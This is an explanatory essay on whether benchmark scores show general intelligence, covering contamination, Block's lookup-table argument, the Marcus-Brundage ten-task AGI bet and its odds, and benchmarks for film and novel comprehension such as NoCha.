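# Tests of general intelligence beyond benchmark scores: the Marcus-Brundage tasks and similar proposals

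## Why a high score may not show understanding

Researchers measure AI systems mostly with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, so anyone can compare two systems on the same material. Some benchmarks resemble school exams, while others require a model to repair software or operate a computer. Tests of general intelligence have the more ambitious aim of finding out whether a system can think flexibly across many kinds of problems, including ones nobody prepared it for. A system that could do this as well as people do would be an artificial general intelligence (AGI).

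Critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubt that benchmark scores are good evidence of understanding. A system might get its answers by pattern matching, using regularities in past data, without understanding the material. In this debate, understanding something means grasping it well enough to answer new questions about it and use it in new situations. The critics have proposed tasks that should be hard to do without understanding. Their best-known list is the ten tasks on which Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage made a bet in December 2024.

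Doubts about what high scores show have grown as benchmarks have saturated faster. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so high that it no longer separates one system from another, and tests that were supposed to last for years now reach that point in months. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of questions designed to be hard for AI, but the leading models gained 30 percentage points on it in a single year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). On SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to fix real faults in software projects, the best result rose from about 60% of the human baseline in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the systems have acquired the ability in question or have got good at the test.

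### Three ways to score well without understanding

A model can score highly without understanding if its training data included the test material or discussion of it, a problem known as contamination. For example, a model trained on a web page that contains an algebra problem and its worked solution can reproduce the solution and get full marks, even if it couldn't have solved the problem itself. Outsiders can rarely check for contamination, because the developers of the most capable models disclose little about them. In 2025 critics accused Meta of using specialised variants of its Llama 4 model to climb leaderboards, and possibly of training on test questions. Meta disputed this.

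A model can also exploit a shortcut in the questions, even if it has never seen them before. Marcus gave an example in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, a January 2020 essay for the online magazine The Gradient. GPT-2 was an OpenAI language model that continued whatever text a user typed. Given "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent", it continued with "Greek". It also got Rome, Rio de Janeiro and Shanghai right. Marcus then tried five smaller places, and the model got only Figueres, in Spain, right. For Mykonos it produced "Creole", and for Hamburg "English". Presumably Athens and Greek appear together in a great deal of text, and Mykonos and Greek in much less. If the test had included only famous cities, GPT-2's word associations would have looked like knowledge of geography.

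The third problem is weak construct validity, which means that a test does not measure well the ability it is said to measure. For example, the website Arena ranks models by the votes of people who compare their answers. The votes measure what visitors prefer, but people often read the ranking as a measure of general capability. Stanford HAI cites a 2025 analysis by Singh and colleagues, which showed that training on more Arena-style data improves results on tests derived from Arena. A developer could therefore game the ranking by raising a model's position without making the model more capable.

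Faulty questions cause a similar problem. The same report gives an invalid-question rate of 42% for GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. The rate across the whole of GSM8K is probably much lower, because the report's chart labels the figure "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the fifty most suspicious questions that turned out to be faulty.

### The same score from a person and from a machine

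We draw conclusions from people's exam marks with less worry because we know a lot about people. A law student has not read most of the web, so memory alone is a poor explanation for a good mark on unfamiliar cases. Human abilities also occur together in familiar combinations, so an examiner can test a few and presume the rest.

AI models can do well on a hard test and still do badly at something most people find easy. Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, working in ordinary language within the 4.5-hour limit. Nobody would think to check whether a human medallist can read a clock. Yet in figures that Stanford HAI published in April 2026, the best model on a test called ClockBench read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. Models may well have improved at this since then.

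The blogger Scott Alexander used a comparison of this kind to argue the opposite in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022). He put some of Marcus's test questions to a five-year-old, who got 73%. GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, got 63%. Alexander argued that five-year-olds reason worse than adults but aren't missing a part of the brain, so silly mistakes don't prove that GPT-3 lacks some essential ingredient either. That is a fair point about mistakes, but it does less to show that the child and the model are alike, since we credit the child with knowing about objects and people based on everything else she does all day, and very little on her test score.

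### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could reply sensibly to any series of remarks using only memorised answers, yet had "the intelligence of a toaster". Block was arguing against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to give such replies. That view grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell them apart.

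A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite, though enormous. If a team of programmers listed every one in which the machine's side makes sense, the machine could converse by searching the list. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge replies with C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It never gives a foolish answer, but it only searches a list, so if it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun beforehand.

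Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, and therefore that no behavioural test can define intelligence. We already reason this way about people. Block imagined a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Once we learn his method, we stop thinking he is a genius, even though his moves are the same.

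Block's list of conversations could never be built, but he didn't think this weakened his argument. His opponents had offered a definition of intelligence, and a conceivable counterexample is enough to refute one. Block roughly estimated that the list would need $10^{1500}$ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) works out a smaller case: with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a table covering every 100-word conversation needs $10{,}000^{100} = 10^{400}$ entries.

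This seems right as a point about definitions. But people who test AI systems mostly want good evidence about existing machines, which is a weaker requirement. For those machines, the size of the table matters a great deal.

### Why new cases are still good evidence

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber replied to Block in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). He agreed that Block's machine is logically possible, but asked what passing the test would show if we accept statistical proof with a tiny, known chance of error.

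If you throw 100 darts at random at a board and 75 land in a red region of unknown size, that region is very unlikely to cover less than half the board. The same reasoning applies to testing a machine, where the board represents all possible questions and the red region represents those the machine would answer properly. Here, a machine has a general capacity if it is right on more than half of all possible questions. The tester draws $k$ questions at random and passes the machine if it gets more than three quarters of them right. Shieber showed that a machine without the general capacity passes with a probability below $e^{-k/16}$, which is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and about 1 in $10^{27}$ for 1,000.

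This establishes the capacity, but Block's machine has the capacity too, so Shieber also had to rule out its lookup table. Shieber's *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) summarises a later calculation based on the physical limits on how much information space and time can hold and transmit. By that calculation, a machine that only memorises could survive a Turing test of a few seconds at most, so anything that lasts longer has to work out at least some of its replies. Shieber claimed only that the argument defeats Block's objection, and accepted that some other objection to the Turing test might still succeed.

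Whether a high score shows understanding depends on how the tester picks the questions. They must be able to come from anywhere in the range being tested, and the machine's makers must not know them in advance. A published benchmark fails both conditions. No physical object could store every conversation, but a table of answers to a published exam of 1,000 questions needs only 1,000 entries. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a multiplication table up to 12 × 12, which is always right within its range but has no entry for 13 × 12. A good test has to include questions outside the table's range, such as that one.

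Today's language models are not simply tables. The second part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) surveys experiments on their behaviour and studies of their internal workings, and concludes, with some qualifications, that they do more than memorise and repeat. But they can memorise some things and work out others. Block also foresaw a machine that combined a relatively small store of conversations with a bag of tricks, and thought it might converse about as well as most people. The practical worry about benchmarks seems to be that a high-scoring model is more like this mixed machine than the giant table.

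### Why hand-picked failures settle little either

Wrong answers may be more informative than right ones, which can mislead. Marcus's 2020 essay used wrong answers from GPT-2 as evidence. When asked to continue a sentence about putting two trophies on a table and then adding another, the model gave a total of five. For four plates with one cookie each, it gave a total of 24 cookies. Marcus concluded that predicting words is not the same as understanding them, and that it was time to consider investing in other approaches. Later that year, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published examples of similar failures by GPT-3.

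In June 2022 Alexander ran some of the failed prompts through a newer version of GPT-3 and reported the results in *My Bet*. The newer model got five to seven right out of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly one marks. Alexander gave the newer model 4.5 out of six on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. Alexander also tried similar prompts to check whether OpenAI had added the right answers by hand, and found no sign that it had.

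Some of the remaining failures looked like faults in the questions. GPT-3 still continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish". But people from New Jersey rarely say in English that they speak fluent English, so "Spanish" is a reasonable continuation. When Alexander asked directly for the likely first language of someone from Trenton, the model produced "English".

Alexander saw a cycle in which a critic lists tasks that supposedly need real intelligence, a bigger pattern matcher does them a year or two later, and the critic finds slightly harder ones. Alexander claimed that none of Marcus's examples had identified a problem that scale could not fix, but didn't claim to have shown that GPT-3 understood anything.

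In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus conceded that models could now handle many of the individual prompts, but argued that they still made the same six kinds of error: mistakes in biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, losing track of objects and people, and lapsing into non sequiturs. He held that these general kinds of failure had to replicate, not the failures on particular prompts. Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find plenty of new failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander disagreed deeply with him about what such failures meant, but turned the bet down because he expected them to succeed.

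Davis and Marcus then reran their whole GPT-3 set. In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022), they counted 71 successes in 157 tests from 2020 (45%) and 40 in 80 from 2022 (50%). With samples this small, a five-point difference could easily be chance. Some answers had also got worse. For example, the model correctly worked out in 2020 that six frogs, less two, plus three, makes seven, but in 2022 it answered five. Davis and Marcus pointed out that Alexander had retested only old failures, so his test could detect improvement but not decline.

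They were right about that, but their own set of prompts was also biased. They had designed the prompts to be hard for language software, tried them first on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped the ones it handled well without recording how many there were. A critic who can try any number of prompts will find failures in almost any system, and if defenders then retest only those failures, they will nearly always find progress.

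After GPT-4 was released in 2023, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that it answered all fifteen prompts in Alexander's post correctly. Commenters immediately raised the possibility of contamination, meaning that GPT-4 might have seen the prompts in training, since they were famous by then. One commenter replied that the blog posts mostly contained GPT-3's wrong answers, so training on them would not obviously teach a model the right ones. Another challenged Marcus by arguing that if whole classes of problem stay hard for these models, someone should be able to build a benchmark that stays hard too.

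### Fixing the test beforehand

Alexander had meanwhile made a better kind of bet with a reader called Vitor, on whether AI could draw complicated scenes correctly. In June 2022 they agreed on five prompts, such as an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick, and named a judge. A model would have ten attempts at each prompt and had to get at least three of the five scenes exactly right by June 2025.

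The bet's rules proved useful when Alexander declared victory after three months, because outside graders looked at the pictures and accepted only one scene out of five. The models of January 2024 got two. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* recounts that an OpenAI model got all five in June 2025, and the judge agreed that Alexander had won. Alexander took the result as support for the broader view that we call pattern matching "real understanding" once the patterns are as deep as those people can match.

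In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but rejected the broader conclusion. The five prompts had been public for three years and were all of one kind, and a single kind of test rarely shows which of several possible mechanisms produced the result. Marcus found half a dozen new failures in under an hour. In one, the model failed four times in a row to depict five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person and a three-headed bear. Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

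A better-designed test could avoid these weaknesses of the image bet. Designers would set the tasks and the pass mark before anyone knew the results, so neither side could choose its examples afterwards. They would use material that did not exist when the model was trained, such as a newly released film, so that stored answers would not help. They would also vary the tasks enough that no single trick could pass them all.

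## The Marcus-Brundage bet: ten tasks and how they are judged

The bet between Marcus and Brundage was an attempt at a test of this kind. Three years before the deadline, they agreed on a pass mark and ten tasks, which range from following a film to making a scientific discovery. Marcus had already collected all of them over a decade, in reply to different claims about AI, which explains some odd features of the list.

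### From one film to ten tasks

In 2014 Marcus proposed in The New Yorker a test he called the comprehension challenge, in which a machine would have to watch a film and say accurately what is going on in it. He returned to the idea in May 2022, when Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus offered to bet $100,000 that Musk was wrong in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*.

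They would first have to agree on what AGI meant. Marcus suggested an intelligence that is "flexible and general", and about as resourceful and reliable as a person's, or more so. Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder whom Marcus credits with the term's current usage, said he was happy with that. Marcus then adapted some predictions that he and Ernest Davis had written for the forecasting site Metaculus, and named five things that AI would still be unable to do in 2029:

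- watch a film and explain who the characters are, what they want and what their conflicts are
- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- convert any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

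Musk would win if AI could do at least three of the five. Marcus argued that if it could do only one or two, nobody could claim to have achieved the "general" part of AGI. He added in June 2024 that a single system would have to do all three.

The same letter explains why Marcus expected AI to fail. Deep learning, the method behind today's AI models, needs a lot of data, and there is very little data about rare situations, so a system can look competent until something unusual happens. Marcus's example was a Tesla that drove into a parked $3 million jet after its owner "summoned" it across a mostly empty airport. People have other ways of reasoning when they lack information. On this view, a new film or an unfamiliar kitchen is a good test because the machine can't rely on having met the same situation many times before.

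Musk did not reply. The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa and others offered to match Marcus's stake. Within days, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) repeated the challenge with the larger sum in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*.

In April 2024 Musk made a stronger forecast, that AI would probably be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet $1 million against it, and the investor Damion Hankejh raised the offer to $10 million, as Marcus recounted in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. Musk didn't answer that either. A few days later Marcus published two lists of things he doubted AI would do by the end of 2025. The first had eleven things ordinary people do, such as following a film, cleaning an unfamiliar house or picking up a new video game. The second had three things that some of the most skilled people manage at least occasionally: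 writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries.

Those three feats suited Marcus's argument with Musk. Musk had said that AI would surpass every individual, so Marcus needed only one intellectual task that the best people could do and AI could not.

Marcus and Brundage announced their bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on 30 December 2024. Brundage, who expected fast progress, had left OpenAI that October after six years, most recently as senior adviser for AGI readiness. Four of the tasks came from the 2022 letter and six from the lists of April 2024.

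| Tier | Task | First listed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary adults | Watch a new mainstream film, follow the twists, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about the characters | 2014 |
| Ordinary adults | Read a new mainstream novel and reliably answer questions about it, including what the text only implies | 2022 |
| Ordinary adults | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, up to New York Times standard, with no obvious hallucinations | 2024 |
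| Ordinary adults | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | 2024 |
| Experts | Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | 2024 |
| Experts | Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by talking to a non-expert, without just joining existing libraries together | 2022 |
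| Most proficient humans | Write Pulitzer-calibre fiction and non-fiction with little or no human involvement | 2024 |
| Most proficient humans | Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human involvement | 2024 |
| Most proficient humans | Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human involvement | 2024 |
| Most proficient humans | Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check | 2022 |

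Marcus and Brundage gave only the number of tasks in each tier, but the order of their list makes it fairly clear which task belongs where. Two of the placements are a little surprising. In April 2024, Marcus had put legal briefs among the things ordinary people do, which was never plausible, and they are now an expert task. Formalisation, rewriting a proof so that a computer can check it line by line, is grouped with Nobel-calibre discovery. It takes skill and patience, but someone else has already found the proof. This placement matters a good deal for the arithmetic of the bet.

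### The physical tasks they left out

Seven of the eleven everyday tasks from April 2024 are missing from the bet:

- driving a car somewhere new, even with hand-lettered signs
- driving off-road without maps, across streams and around fallen trees
- learning to ride a mountain bike on forest trails
- cleaning unfamiliar homes
- making coffee or breakfast in a random kitchen
- babysitting in an unfamiliar home
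- looking after an elderly or infirm person

Marcus and Brundage also dropped the 2022 letter's cooking task, because they did not want the result to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics.

The first reason is good if the aim is to test understanding, since a robot might know how to make breakfast but drop the eggs because it has bad hands. But some of the missing tasks need more than physical skill. A babysitter has to notice what a child is about to do, and Marcus's description of elder care included the person's psychological needs. His argument about rare events also applies most directly to unfamiliar roads and kitchens. Because the bet leaves these tasks out, an AI system could do all ten and we still wouldn't know whether it could safely look after a toddler.

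One reader objected that Marcus and Brundage's list was "overly tainted by the LLM era" (LLM stands for large language model) and that these were the things AI companies wished their models could do. That reader would instead look for a machine that can answer a whole new class of questions after a person explains why one of its answers was wrong. None of the ten tasks tests this directly, although learning a video game comes close.

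### How the judges decide

Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. Under the announced terms, a panel of judges whom both men must accept decides the outcome and has broad discretion. The judges may consult anyone they like and take months to decide. They may also give an opinion on how general the successful systems are.

The bet is less strict than Marcus's offer to Musk, which eventually required a single system. Ten completely separate systems would not count, but developers can tailor a system to a task to some degree. Marcus and Brundage justified this tailoring by noting that we don't expect a person to write an outstanding screenplay without ever having seen a film or tried to write a screenplay. A system built at great expense for one task alone would fail the test.

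The judges also have to consider what AI could do, even if nobody has made it do it. Perhaps no company will bother to produce obituaries of the required quality because there is no money in them, and the two men did not want that to decide the bet. They suggested a limit of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task, or $10 million and roughly two years of one person's time for all ten.

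This rule favours Brundage, but it helps him much more with some tasks than with others. If there is doubt about legal briefs, the judges can ask AI to write some and have a lawyer read them. But they could hardly credit AI with a Nobel-calibre discovery it hasn't made, because the only convincing way to show that AI could make one for $1 million is more or less to make it.

Another reader asked about repeatability, noting that "you can always get a single fluke". Marcus and Brundage wrote "reliably" into the novel and code tasks and left the standard open for most of the others. Suppose a system invents a case in one legal brief out of five. If the judges read a single brief, it has an 80% chance of passing. If they ask for 20 clean briefs in a row, its chance is about 1%. The number of briefs could easily decide whether AI passes, and the judges can choose that number after seeing what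 the systems can do.

Only formalisation has a numerical pass mark. The original wording covered arbitrary proofs, and the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about how the challenge was set up. After Litt discussed it with Davis, who had first framed the task, the bettors limited it to proofs whose cited theorems and definitions are already in libraries of formal mathematics, or can be traced back to those libraries by reading a limited but unspecified number of extra pages. AI has to succeed on 20 papers out of 20, from different areas of mathematics. The bettors called the revision a softening, and it does remove a great deal of background work, but a perfect score is a severe demand. A system that succeeds on 95% of such papers would get all 20 right only 36% of the time, and it would need to succeed on about 97% to have an even chance.

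The code task also sets a number, 10,000 lines, but it is not very useful. As one reader pointed out, an operating system kernel or a compiler is far harder to write than a copy of a blogging site. Programming languages also differ in how much they can express in a line, so 10,000 lines of Prolog may contain hundreds of times as much logic as 10,000 lines of Cobol. The judges will have to decide what sort of program they want.

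Discretion lets judges accept a good answer that would be wrong under a fixed answer key. A reader described an argument over the holidays about how far the film is meant to portray Baroness Schraeder as a Nazi sympathiser. Several people in the room had seen it more than five times and still couldn't say. Someone on the bettors' side replied that nobody expects machines to resolve what filmmakers have left open, and that a great answer might be "hard to say", with the considerations on each side.

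Whether discretion can prevent gaming is less clear. One reader invoked Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Companies compete to beat the latest AI test, and nobody has that kind of commercial interest in a person's exam. The reader wanted to look at how a system represents the world and reasons about it, which is close to Block's view that intelligence depends on how behaviour comes about. Using new films and novels stops a developer from storing the answers, but the ten person-weeks of preparation that Marcus and Brundage allow are enough to prepare a system for the kinds of question that judges tend to ask about films.

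### What the odds imply

If AI can do eight or more of the tasks, Marcus donates $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage donates $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Let *p* be the chance that Brundage wins. His expected gain, 2,000 × *p*, equals his expected loss, 20,000 × (1 − *p*), when *p* is 10/11, or about 91%. So the terms make sense for Brundage only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 91%. They make sense for Marcus if he thinks that chance is below 91%, even if he expects Brundage will probably win. Marcus and Brundage were therefore right to add a note to the announcement asking readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

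The odds aren't a precise guide to Brundage's beliefs either. Both men pledged to donate their sums whoever wins, so $22,000 goes to charity and the winner chooses where. Brundage is risking the right to direct his own donation in return for a chance to direct another $2,000. They said they made the bet to contribute concrete predictions to public discussion. Someone might well accept those terms for that purpose while less than 91% confident of winning.

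Brundage still wins if AI fails two of the ten tasks. The two lower tiers contain six tasks, so even if AI does all of them, he needs two of the top four. One can be formalisation, but the other has to be a Pulitzer-calibre body of writing, an Oscar-calibre screenplay or a Nobel-calibre discovery. A reader of Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, noticed that the bet requires at least one of these three. If AI fails one of the six easier tasks, Brundage needs two of the three.

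Eight out of ten is harder to reach than it sounds. Suppose that each task has an 80% chance and that the tasks are independent, so that success on one tells us nothing about the others. AI would then do eight tasks on average. The chance that it does exactly eight, nine or ten is:

$$\binom{10}{8}0.8^8 \times 0.2^2+\binom{10}{9}0.8^9 \times 0.2+0.8^{10}\approx 0.30+0.27+0.11=0.68$$

That is well short of 91%. To get there, each task would need a chance of about 89%.

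The tasks are not really independent. Film summaries, biographies and legal briefs all require a system that doesn't make things up, so a system could fail all three without a general fix for hallucination. The same judges will also mark every task, and a strict panel is likely to be strict throughout.

Dependence between the tasks can raise or lower the chance of eight or more successes. If the ten tasks either all succeeded or all failed, that chance would be 80%. If instead AI progress were equally likely to go well or badly, each task might have a 95% chance if it went well and a 65% chance if it went badly. Each task would still have an 80% chance overall, but the chance of eight or more would drop to about 63%.

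A Nobel-calibre discovery is less likely than a good obituary, so a more realistic calculation assumes that AI will complete the seven tasks that don't involve a prize. Brundage then needs one of the other three. If those three were independent, he would have to give each about a 55% chance to be 91% sure of getting one. But a system that can write a great novel can probably write a fine screenplay too. If AI either completes both writing tasks or fails at both, the required chance rises to about 70%.

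In Metaculus's *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance and Brundage 17%. At 17%, Brundage's expected loss is about $16,000. Metaculus forecasters were much more optimistic about AI's chances on Marcus's older list. They gave a 96% chance that AI would achieve more than two of its tasks before 2030, with 99% for answering questions about a novel and 90% for formalising proofs. The older list's deadline is two years later, which explains some of the difference. The rest presumably comes from the number of tasks and from the prizes.

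### Is the bar above human level?

Several readers made this complaint as soon as the bet appeared. One wrote that completing the prize-level tasks would show substantially more than AGI and that they were "verging on 'super' intelligence". Another suggested that such a system would be better than 99% of people, and a third thought 99.99999% was more accurate.

They are right about people. A typical adult might manage the four tasks in the bottom tier, though writing a New York Times obituary would be hard. A good lawyer or a good programmer would manage five. Very few people have written a Pulitzer-calibre book or made a Nobel-calibre discovery. Probably no one who has ever lived could do eight of the ten, so a definition of general intelligence based on that pass mark would exclude every human.

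Marcus and Brundage made the weaker claim that eight of the ten would be "strong evidence" of generality, so a system could be general and still fail. Running a marathon in under three hours shows that someone is fit, but plenty of fit people can't do it. The complaint therefore shows that we should learn much less if Marcus wins, but not that the bet is a bad test if Brundage wins. AI could follow any film, learn any game, write sound briefs and large programs, formalise every proof on the list, and still lose Brundage the bet because it can't write a great novel.

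The bar is this high because Marcus added the prize-level feats in April 2024 in reply to Musk's forecast of an AI smarter than any single person. They were at the right level for that purpose. The announcement of the bet reflects both sources by describing the criteria as covering AGI and also intelligence "on par with leading humans". It then presents success on the combined list as evidence of AGI. A system that could handle films, novels and code would have won on the terms of the 2022 letter, but in the bet it would have three of the eight tasks it needs.

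There are decent reasons for including some very hard tasks, as the harder list does, but they don't justify requiring outstanding art or science in a test of flexible comprehension. A language model has taken in far more books, films and legal cases than any person could, so it may not be fair to compare it with one person who had to choose a career. The bet also allows more than one system, which makes a team of people a better comparison than an individual. And a real discovery can't have been in the training data, whereas an adequate answer about a conventional film might need little more than knowledge of other films.

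The difficulty of the writing tasks also depends on what the judges take "calibre" to mean. One reader suggested giving people books and screenplays they had never read, some by AI and some by prize-winners, and asking them which were which. If they grouped an AI text with the prize-winners, AI would pass. The reader thought both writing tasks might be feasible on that basis. If a panel instead required a book that critics would still admire in ten years, the task would be much harder, and the panel could not check the result by the deadline.

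In 2026 Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued in a comment in *Nature* that human-level AI has already arrived. One can agree with them and still expect Marcus to win, because Brundage wins only if AI achieves at least one thing far beyond nearly all humans.

### Forecasts and verdicts so far

The day after the announcement, Marcus predicted with high confidence in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. He added that he wouldn't be shocked if none were reliably solved. Manifold's prediction market *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* showed a 28% chance that some AI would solve more than four in 2025.

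A year after the forecast, Marcus counted it as correct in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, writing that no system had solved more than four of the tasks "(or maybe any)". By his own count, he got sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions for 2025 right. He also predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027.

An outside reviewer, jessicata, who scores AI predictions every year on the forum LessWrong, also marked the forecast correct, but thought that AI could perhaps pass the reading comprehension task. One commenter said that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, could probably pass the code task too, since 10,000 lines is not a lot in some languages. Marcus's forecast was safe because it would have been right whether AI could do none of the tasks or four of them, so its success is little evidence of how close AI was to the pass mark.

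In 2025, Brundage predicted "something pretty clearly superhuman in most respects by end of 2027", and said this was very rough. jessicata's review quotes that forecast, which is still open, and marks another of his as likely false. In that one, he wrote that AI capabilities dangerous enough to cause a very serious incident, with billions in damage or hundreds of deaths, seemed likely to arrive in 2025. According to the announcement of the bet, he isn't sure such a rapid pace is ideal and thinks there should be "brakes".

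On 31 August 2026, Musk forecast that AI would be superhuman at anything digital by the end of 2027. His forecast has the same deadline as the bet and also leaves out physical work. Marcus (2026) again responded to Musk two days later, writing in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that the number of the ten tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". At a conference in Dubai in December 2026, Marcus said that AGI would not arrive in 2027 and that current systems lack reliability and deep comprehension, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*.

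Marcus's figure of about zero is one bettor's opinion, given in a single sentence of an essay on Musk's forecasts. He was counting tasks that AI has solved, but the judges must also count any task that AI could do with $1 million of computing and ten weeks of a person's work, even if nobody has tried it. The two counts could differ widely for films, briefs and programs.

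## Following a new film or novel

The first two tasks that Marcus and Brundage set are following a new film without reading reviews and answering questions about a new novel. Most adults do these things for fun. Researchers have built several tests close to one task or the other, but none covers everything the bet requires.

### Separating comprehension from memory

An AI model can answer questions about *Jaws* without watching it, because people have written so much about it. Using a new work avoids this, but outsiders often don't know exactly when a model's training ended. *DIS-CO* (2025), a study of whether models had trained on particular films, treats films from 2022 or earlier as ones the models may have trained on and films from 2024 or later as ones they can't have. It excludes films from January to September 2023 as uncertain. A judge would also have to switch off web access, because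 plot summaries of a big film appear within days of its release.

Researchers usually can't share new films because of copyright, so most film tests use old films and check for memorization with a closed-book baseline, in which the model answers the same questions without being shown the film. *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films* (Bamman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses 779 multiple-choice questions about 61 films from the 1960s or earlier. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 scored between 38.8% and 40.7% when given only the film's title and year.

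The researchers then removed 151 questions that models could answer from memory, which brought the models' closed-book scores down to about the level of guessing. From memory, the models had done best on topics that critics like to discuss, such as symbolism and the portrayal of gender, and much worse on what is visible in a particular shot. The removal therefore shifted the test away from interpretive questions, which are closest to what Marcus wanted to test.

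Film researchers also use a subtitles-only baseline, in which the model reads the dialogue but sees and hears nothing. If it does as well this way as with the whole film, it could have got its answers from the dialogue alone. Dialogue leaves out a good deal that viewers use. In an experiment in *Context and Comprehension in Film*, people watching a scene with a bomb were less likely to predict the explosion when the researchers removed the soundtrack.

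### Novels: true and false claims in pairs

The best-designed test for novels is NoCha, short for "a novel challenge". Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024), in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, asked 23 readers to write claims about novels they had read. Of the 67 books, 63 came out in 2023 or 2024 and four were classics. The claims come in pairs, one true and one false, which differ as little as possible. The model is given the entire book, about 98,600 words on average, and one claim at a time, and must say whether the claim is true. It gets credit for a pair only if it judges both claims correctly.

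NoCha's website gives an example from the fantasy novel *The Tainted Cup*. A character called Nusis tries to work out what type of portal a "reagents key" opens. The true claim is that she can't, despite her skills, and the false claim is that she can. She fails because the object is actually the cure for a kind of poisoning, which neither claim mentions. One model wrongly rejected the true claim on the grounds that the key hadn't come from a certain wooden chest. It didn't raise this objection to the false claim, which places the key in the same chest. The model would have got one mark out of two on an ordinary true-or-false test, but NoCha gave it none because it had misjudged one claim in the pair.

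A model that guesses at random gets both claims in a pair right 25% of the time. A model that always answers "true" gets half the individual claims right but none of the pairs. Gemma-10M, a small model, came close to doing this. With a simplified prompt, it got about 77.5% of the true claims and 18.7% of the false ones right, but only 7.5% of the pairs.

In 2024 the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, got 55.8% of the pairs right. Claude 3 Opus got 49.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 48.1%, while every model with downloadable weights scored below 25%. Karpinska and colleagues report that people who had read the same books judged 97.4% of individual claims correctly (148 out of 152). GPT-4o's comparable score on individual claims was about 77%. If the readers' mistakes were independent, they would have got about 95% of pairs right.

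The models did worst when they had to combine information from throughout the novel, getting 41.6% of pairs right, compared with 59.8% when one or two sentences were enough. GPT-4 Turbo scored only 40.2% on NoCha, although it had scored 100% on a "needle in a haystack" test, where a model has to find one planted sentence in a long text. The models also did better on historical fiction (56.4%) than on fantasy and other speculative fiction (38.8%). They may have been relying on what they already knew about the real world, but the readers may also have written harder claims about the fantasy books.

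Paired claims are hard to game only if the system can't use the pairing. If it can compare both claims and use the fact that exactly one is true, it only has to pick the likelier one, and guessing earns 50%. In *SciClaimEval* (2026), a paired test about scientific papers, every model's pair score was lower than its ordinary score. *SciTrue* (2026) describes an entry in a contest based on that test. The contest allowed entries to use the pairing rule, which raised this entry's pair score from 73.0% to 93.5% without making the system any better at reading papers.

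There is little evidence about newer models. The NoCha team added 164 pairs from 13 more books in November 2024, according to NoCha's *A Novel Challenge for long-context language models*, and keeps nearly all of the data private to prevent contamination. The top NoCha score in Wizwand's *SOTA Long narrative understanding QA benchmarks and papers with code* is 65.1%, for MiA-RAG, a method that looks up relevant passages. That score is weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would do if given the whole book, and nobody seems to have published their scores.

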